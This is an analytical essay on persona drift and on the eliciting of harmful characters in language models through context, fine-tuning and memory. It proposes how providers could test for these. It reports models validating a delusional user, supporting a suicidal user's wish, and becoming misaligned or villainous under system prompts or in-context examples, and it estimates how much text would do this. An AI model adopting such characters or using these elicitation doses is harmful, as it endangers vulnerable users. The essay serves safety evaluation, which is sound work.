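The researchers also describe individual conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a conscious AI and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen answered carefully at first but ended by assuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality. In another, Llama came to support a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise the emergency. Lu and colleagues designed these conversations to resemble situations that might go wrong. The examples therefore show that such failures can happen without anyone asking for a harmful character, but they don't show how common the failures are.

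They then limited the drift with what they call activation capping. At each of several layers, they replace the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where τ is the lowest position they allow. Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If a reply's position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, and the formula adds 2v, which brings the position up to 5. With suitable settings, capping cut harmful answers to prompts that impose a harmful character by nearly 60%, without lowering the scores of Qwen and Llama on tests of general ability. In reruns of the conversations about isolation and suicide, the models suggested contact with other people. In a closed product, only the provider could do this.

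### Why coding looks stable in one study and not in the other

Lu and colleagues found that coding conversations keep a model close to the default assistant, but Ding and colleagues found drift in coding sessions. The most likely reason is that they measured at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering coding questions, and Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself. If the latest message largely determines how close a reply is to the default assistant, both results can be right. A model could behave as an ordinary assistant while it works and show the session's influence only when someone asks about its tastes.

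The two measures may also capture different things. After Qwen 3 32B had read part of a real session, Ding and colleagues pushed its activations back along the Assistant Axis. Its position on the axis recovered, but the judge's scores for its manner did not, and if anything they fell. The experiment changed one layer of one model, so it doesn't show that the axis is irrelevant to manner. But a provider monitoring only the axis could miss the kind of change that appears in the coding sessions, and one monitoring only manner could perhaps miss movement along the axis.

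Neither study covers the most worrying case well. Ding and colleagues studied real sessions with current models but did not measure values. Lu and colleagues observed harmful behaviour, but they used simulated users, conversations of no more than 15 turns, and three open-weight models that were well behind the frontier and did not use extended reasoning.

### Conversations between models

A human user keeps bringing new material into a conversation, but when two models talk, each mostly responds to what the other has just written, and the exchange may settle into a pattern. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, staged 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics between models from six developers and converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content.

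When two copies of the same model debated, the conversations began alike across models, but each model's debates ended in a region of their own, whatever the topic. The result was similar when the copies had no sides to argue and when the researchers repeated some of the debates. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the states that a physical system settles into.

In debates between different models, the endings usually moved towards each other, but not equally. Ko and Geiping measured how far a model's ending had moved along the line from its own usual ending to its partner's:

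α = (m − s) · (p − s) / |p − s|²

Here s and p are the endings the model and its partner each reach when debating a copy of themselves, and m is the model's ending in the mixed debate. A model unaffected by its partner scores 0, and one that moves all the way to the partner's usual ending scores 1. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so too.

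These are changes in style and subject matter more than in values. When the researchers asked the models for their opinions after each turn, some moved towards a neutral position and others kept the side they had been given. Models can also drift without an opponent. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 report by Anthropic that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. In a chat between one person and one model, the person's messages should usually interrupt this loop, but when agents exchange messages with other agents, no person is there to interrupt it.

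### What ChatGPT remembers

Saved memory can outlast the conversation it came from. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the product can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. Saved memories are details that the user has asked ChatGPT to keep or that it has saved as useful. A newer version replaces the list of separate items with a broad summary that is updated continually.

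ChatGPT looks through this material for relevant details when they are likely to improve an answer, rather than adding all of it to every conversation. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of a user who once said that they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may also use remembered details to write a web search, which can affect what the model retrieves.

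Users can see part of what ChatGPT remembers. They can read a summary or ask ChatGPT about its memory, and a list of sources may appear under an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary may leave things out and that the sources may not show everything that shaped a response. Deleting a fact takes several steps because it can be stored in several places.

| What the user does | What happens | What may remain |
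|---|---|---|
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | A saved memory created from it |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats, and logs for up to 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original source |
| Turns off the use of chat history | OpenAI schedules the remembered information for deletion within 30 days | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
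| Turns off memory | ChatGPT stops using memory to personalise answers | Past chats, from which it can form new memories later |
| Starts a temporary chat | The chat adds nothing to memory | Existing memories still apply unless the user opts out at the start |

### Effects of memory on behaviour

Memory is meant to change the model's behaviour. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, a background process called "dreaming" selects useful information from the user's chats. By OpenAI's own figures, cited in the article, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% between 2025 and 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. These figures measure success at remembering, but they don't show whether remembered details also change the model's answers to unrelated questions, as a new character would.

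Evidence from other kinds of context is mixed. About six biographical facts in the context were enough to make Llama adopt a famous figure's identity, and a memory can easily hold six facts. But those facts described the character the model was to play and were written as its own past answers, whereas most memories describe the user. Gemini rarely copied reckless advice when it was presented as information to consult, and notes about someone's diet or job look much more like information than like a pattern to continue.

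Notes about how the user wants the model to behave are a more likely route. Custom instructions, which ChatGPT can apply across conversations, guide the model directly, and a two-sentence system prompt was enough to give GPT-4.1 a villain's identity. Past chats could also matter, since Ding and colleagues found that text from an unrelated coding session shifted a model's manner as much as the session's own text did. If ChatGPT brings enough of an old chat into a new one, some of the old manner might carry over, although a few retrieved details would be far shorter than the roughly 30,000 characters in their main tests. Settling this would require asking the same unrelated questions with memory on, with memory off and with neutral notes of the same length.

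### OpenAI's statements about long chats

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges. It said that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, meaning that the training has less influence on the model's answers. In OpenAI's example, the model correctly mentions a suicide hotline when a user first expresses intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

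A week later, OpenAI announced plans in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and to introduce parental controls. In October 2025, it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had updated its default model. OpenAI had also built a new test from difficult long conversations based on real situations, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on it. The report also describes reminders to take a break during long sessions, and training the model to encourage users to keep up their relationships with other people. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is a large number of people given its hundreds of millions of users.

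The next change, in May 2026, used saved context as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, ChatGPT uses them only in rare cases, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. They are separate from ordinary memory, and turning memory off does not disable this use of context. A request that looks harmless in a new chat may look risky alongside a note that the user recently talked about hurting someone.

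OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, the gains were 39% and 52%. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI ran the tests internally and designed them to be difficult, so they don't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. They also cover only acute danger to the user or to other people, so a model whose manner or opinions had shifted over a long conversation would still pass if it handled a crisis correctly.

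## Whether withholding the weights narrows what must be checked

A long coding session can change a model's manner without anyone intending it, and a few lines of deliberately written text can change a good deal more. Neither requires access to the weights. The argument for checking more than the default assistant in a closed product has three premises:

1. A check of the default assistant tells the provider only about the kinds of conversation it tested.
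2. A small amount of fine-tuning can bring out other characters in the same model.
3. Text in the context can bring out some of those characters without any fine-tuning.

If these hold, a provider that keeps its weights private still has to look beyond the default assistant.

### How well the premises hold up

A clean test result can rule out less than it seems to. Suppose a provider runs 3,000 fresh conversations and sees no hostile answers. The true rate is then probably below 0.1%, or −6.9 in log-odds. If the rate is just under that limit and the behaviour follows the formula of Bigelow and colleagues with γ = 1 and α = 0.5, about 48 in-context examples would make a hostile answer as likely as not. At 60 tokens each, they would take up less than 3,000 tokens.

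The premise about fine-tuning is true, but it depends on the model and the data. Insecure code made only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models broadly misaligned in both runs. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. The training strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Fine-tuning on synthetic question-and-answer pairs reliably caused emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on human-written documents with the same content did not. Similarly, when given reckless advice in context, Gemini copied it from worked examples but almost never from documents. The two experiments used different models, but both suggest that a model picks up a character mainly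 from text that looks like an assistant's replies.

The argument doesn't depend on the premise about fine-tuning. If context can bring out other characters, the provider has a reason to test for them even if fine-tuning could not. The fine-tuning results are useful as a warning about which characters a model may contain. They also apply to the provider's own training, which continues when outsiders have no access. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* cites a 2026 OpenAI report that a quirk from training one persona can surface throughout a deployed model, and an earlier finding that even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety.

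The premise about context holds for some models and some characters. A two-sentence system prompt gave GPT-4.1 a villain's identity, and biographical facts gave Llama the identity of a famous figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed when given in-context examples. The argument therefore gives providers a reason to check for harmful characters, but it doesn't imply that they will find one in every model.

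### The same model with more inputs

A character that appears in response to text is still behaviour of the model that the provider checked. The provider has to test more inputs, but only on one set of weights. A developer that publishes its weights has a harder task, because anyone can create a new model from them, and no test of the original fully covers the new one. Withholding the weights therefore narrows the check, which is probably the best reason to think that closed products are easier to assure.

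The remaining inputs are still far too many to test in full. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether some prompt of reasonable length makes a given transformer produce a given answer is NP-complete, even for one question. There is therefore probably no shortcut that always works. A proposed prompt is easy to verify, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one, or rules one out, in every case. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so real models may be easier to search, and automated methods often find effective prompts in practice. But a provider that searches and finds no such prompt has not shown that none exists.

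### Characters and models that resist

Fine-tuning a model on old bird names made it answer as though it lived in the 1800s, but putting ninety examples of such names in the context did not. This suggests that users may be unable to bring out that character without access to the weights. However, the experiment tested only whether the same data worked in both fine-tuning and context. Different text might well bring out a similar character, since a system prompt was enough to make Llama play Charles Darwin in tests by Sturgeon and colleagues. Nobody has compared the Darwin character with the one from the bird names, so the Darwin result is a reason to doubt that the weights are needed but doesn't settle the question.

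Some models also resisted, but resistance to one kind of context is weak evidence of resistance to another. GPT-5.5 gave no broadly misaligned answers in Liu and colleagues' experiments, yet it nearly always chose an unsafe step in Rodríguez Salgado's scenarios when the system prompt asked it to stay consistent with a harmful history.

### Role-play and goals

Many in-context characters seem to be role-play, so they may be weak evidence of what a model would pursue on its own. In support of this, Sturgeon and colleagues found that their persona-trained models often stayed in character but took back a false belief when challenged. The emergently misaligned Llama, however, stood by misaligned false claims 56% of the time and by ordinary truths only 35% of the time, while models without this training showed the reverse pattern.

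How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. If the provider wants to know whether users could get harmful advice, the advice counts whether or not the model is playing a part. If the provider wants to know whether the model has hidden goals, a villainous response to a prompt is poor evidence that it does, and a refusal to play a villain is not much better evidence that it doesn't. For that purpose, the provider could fine-tune internal copies of the model and study the results, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

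### Filters, labels and logs

The provider of a closed product handles every message, so it can filter text, label its source and keep records. It can also withdraw a faulty model from every user at once, which a developer that has published its weights can't do. In one test, a system message marking text as untrusted removed Gemini's misaligned answers.

Filters, labels and logs all have gaps. Content filters let through nearly all of the biographical prompts because no single fact was harmful. Labels depend on the software that assembles the context, and Liu and colleagues warn that merging tool results and assistant messages into one block removes cues about their source that some models use. Logs help mostly after the fact, and only if reviewers know what to look for. These protections are therefore a reason to test the whole product with them switched on, as well as the bare model. A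 provider that tests only the product may miss a weakness that appears when a developer builds a different application on the same model.

### The two routes as sources of risk

The table compares the two routes and adds saved memory, which works through the context but lasts longer.

| | Fine-tuning by someone with the weights | Text in a conversation | Saved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Characters already in the model, and some new behaviour | Mostly characters that the training data represents well | Unmeasured, but no wider than other text |
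| Dose | From 90 examples to several thousand in the persona and misalignment studies | From two sentences to a few dozen examples | Short notes and passages from past chats |
| Permanence | Until someone retrains or replaces the model | Until the text leaves the window | Until someone deletes the notes and their sources |
| Users affected | Everyone who uses that copy | One user, or many if they share a system prompt or retrieved page | One user, in many conversations |
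| Visibility | The original developer may see nothing | The provider holds the full text | The provider holds it, and the user may see only part |
| Reversal | More training, with uncertain results | A new conversation | Deletion in several places, or a chat without memory |
| Safety training | Fine-tuning can weaken it in every conversation | It stays in the weights, but may have less influence | The same as for other text |

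The largest differences are in permanence and in what happens to safety training. Someone who fine-tunes a copy of a model can weaken its refusals and pass it on to others. A user who changes a closed model's behavior through text doesn't alter its weights, and may still get refusals. But unchanged weights don't guarantee that the model will refuse. In the *Personascope* tests, GPT-4.1 refused a harmful request when in-context examples had made it act like a villain, but not when a system prompt had.

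Text in a model's context can also affect many people, because a developer may use one system prompt for thousands of customers, and a popular web page can enter the context of anyone whose search retrieves it. Hosted fine-tuning falls between prompting a model and fine-tuning released weights. The customer gets a permanently changed model, but the provider can inspect the training file, test the result and shut the model down.

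Saved memory can affect whatever a prompt can, and it lasts across chats, somewhat as a fine-tune does. Its main risk is that notes from earlier chats can influence the first reply in a new one. A provider that tests only accounts with empty memories is testing a condition that many regular users never encounter.

### Whether either set of characters contains the other

Unlimited fine-tuning could produce almost any behaviour, including nearly everything that context can produce. A comparison is more useful if it limits both, for example to a few hundred training examples and one context window of text.

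*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear theoretical account of what prompting can achieve. It treats a trained model as a Bayesian predictor that has learned a range of tasks. For any single task in that range, some prompt makes the ideal predictor perform almost perfectly. A prompt may not be enough if the target is substantially new or is a mixture of several tasks.

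They tested this on small networks trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt with one head and seven tails gives the right prediction, 2/10. A longer prompt, with 19 heads and 79 tails, gives 20/100, and the prediction stays close to 20% as new flips arrive.

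In the harder task, each sequence comes from a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After ten heads and eight tails, the evidence favours the 80% coin by 16 to 1, so the best prediction for the next flip is about 76% heads. The predictor trained on random coins gives 11/20, or 55%. A longer prompt makes it slower to change its estimate, so no prompt gives the right behaviour. Genewein and colleagues found that even soft prompts, which are tuned vectors that need not correspond to any words, could not fully solve this task, but fine-tuning the weights could.

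A model that is hostile in some conversations and normal in others may be like the mixture of two coins. Text might bring out either character without reproducing how often a fine-tuned model shows each. The difference matters little for a safety check, because the provider needs to find the hostile character.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) also proves a limit, constructing a dataset with two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make a single-layer transformer reproduce. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the amount of new information a transformer can learn through a tuned prompt has an upper bound, however long the prompt, and that the number of separate items it can memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Typed text is a special case of a soft prompt, so the same limits apply to users of a closed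 product. But these limits concern new information, and a prompt that brings out a character the model already has only needs to select it.

Yu and colleagues prove a similar limit for ordinary text. For some sets of questions, no transformer can give every possible set of answers with prompts of reasonable length. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that one fixed transformer can compute any computable function if it gets the right prompt. Both results can be true because the proofs define success differently and the second concerns a transformer designed to carry out instructions in its prompt, though neither describes a trained chat model.

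Another theorem applies more directly to behaviour that safety training has made rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) models an assistant as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved part. If the bad part keeps any probability and is sufficiently different from the good part, some prompt brings it out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. Related results cover misalignment over several turns of a conversation and models with a protective system prompt. A real model may not divide neatly into two such parts, and the necessary prompt may be longer than any context window or trigger a filter. The theorem also doesn't apply to behaviour that training has removed completely.

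Yu and colleagues also show that the effect of a short prompt fades as the answer gets longer. This doesn't imply that a character set up by the prompt will fade too, because their proof compares the model with and without the prompt while keeping the answer so far the same. If that answer is already in character, it can keep the character going after the prompt has lost most of its influence.

Neither set of characters seems likely to contain the other, then, when the doses of context and fine-tuning are both limited. The overlap is probably large for characters that the training data represents well. Fine-tuning can add behaviour that the model did not already have. Context may have an advantage for characters with many specific details, as the *InterviewSim* results suggest, but nobody has found a character that context can bring out and a small fine-tune can't.

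### An invented context budget

The formula of Bigelow and colleagues gives a rough way to ask whether enough examples fit in a context window. Suppose safety training has lowered the starting log-odds of a hostile character to b = −20, and that γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5. The transition point is

N* = (20 / 0.5)² = 1,600

At 60 tokens each, the 1,600 examples take up 96,000 tokens, so they fit in a 200,000-token window but not in a 32,000-token one. The smaller window holds at most 533 examples, which raise the log-odds of a hostile answer to about −8.5, or roughly one in 4,700. On these assumptions, a longer window makes a rare behaviour likely without any change to the weights.

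The result is very sensitive to α. The next table changes only that constant.

| α | Examples needed | Tokens | Fits in 32,000 | Fits in 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 468 | 28,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1,600 | 96,000 | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 10,119 | 607,000 | No | No |

A provider would also struggle to estimate the constants. With b = −20, the model would give a hostile answer in about one fresh conversation in 485 million. Even after 128 examples, the most that Bigelow and colleagues tested, the rate would be about one in 1.7 million. The provider can read the probability of a fixed answer such as "yes" directly from the model, but a hostile character can produce too many different answers to list.

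There are other reasons not to extrapolate from 128 examples to 1,600. Bigelow and colleagues mostly tested small models, compressed to 4 bits, on personas that such models pick up quickly. Their largest model needed far fewer examples, while a task with swapped sentiment labels needed many more, so an estimate could be too high or too low. Real curves can also turn downwards, as Gemini's did with reckless finance advice. Yu and colleagues prove that when a prompt is far longer than the answer, a model can give nearly the same answer whatever the question. They don't show whether this happens within the context windows of current products.

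The number of tokens that fit in the context window is therefore a poor measure of risk. A provider would also find it fairly easy to notice a prompt with 1,600 hostile examples. Short texts that look harmless and work in small amounts are harder to catch.

### What a check would measure

A useful check would measure how much text it takes to change the model, how far its behaviour moves and how long the change lasts.

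The transition point is too lenient a measure of dose for harmful behaviour. With b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the transition point is 36 examples, but two examples raise the rate from 0.25% to 1%. The provider should therefore choose an acceptable rate and look for the smallest dose that pushes the rate above it. It should test both small and large doses and compare each with neutral text of the same length. It should also repeat the test for every channel, since the same words can have different effects in a system prompt, a past reply, a retrieved page and a saved note.

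To measure how far behaviour changes, the provider should ask questions on subjects unrelated to the text, make harmful requests and ask the model to drop the character, recording refusals and incoherent answers separately. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate at which a fine-tuned persona appears in its own subject area often predicts its rate elsewhere. This may not hold for in-context characters, but if it does, a provider could estimate the broad effect from a narrow test that takes less work.

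A tester who searches for the prompt that best brings out a character needs to test that prompt on fresh questions, because it may work only on the questions used to find it. Yu and colleagues give a worst-case bound that allows for any choice of prompt. For a prompt of up to 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the tester would need about 477,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the measured success rate is within ten percentage points of the true one. Fewer than 200 are enough if the tester fixes the prompt first and then draws new questions at random.

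The provider would need separate tests of how long a character lasts. After bringing one out, it could add ordinary messages and count how many it takes for the model to return to normal. It could then compact the conversation, delete the original text and start a new chat with memory on. Each test needs repeating, because in an example from Lu and colleagues, a recovery worked in only half of the reruns.

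The provider would have to repeat the whole check for each release, since successive versions of Claude Opus drifted by very different amounts in Ding and colleagues' coding sessions. Liu and colleagues point out that a closed model's name doesn't identify a fixed version, so they recorded the date they used each one.
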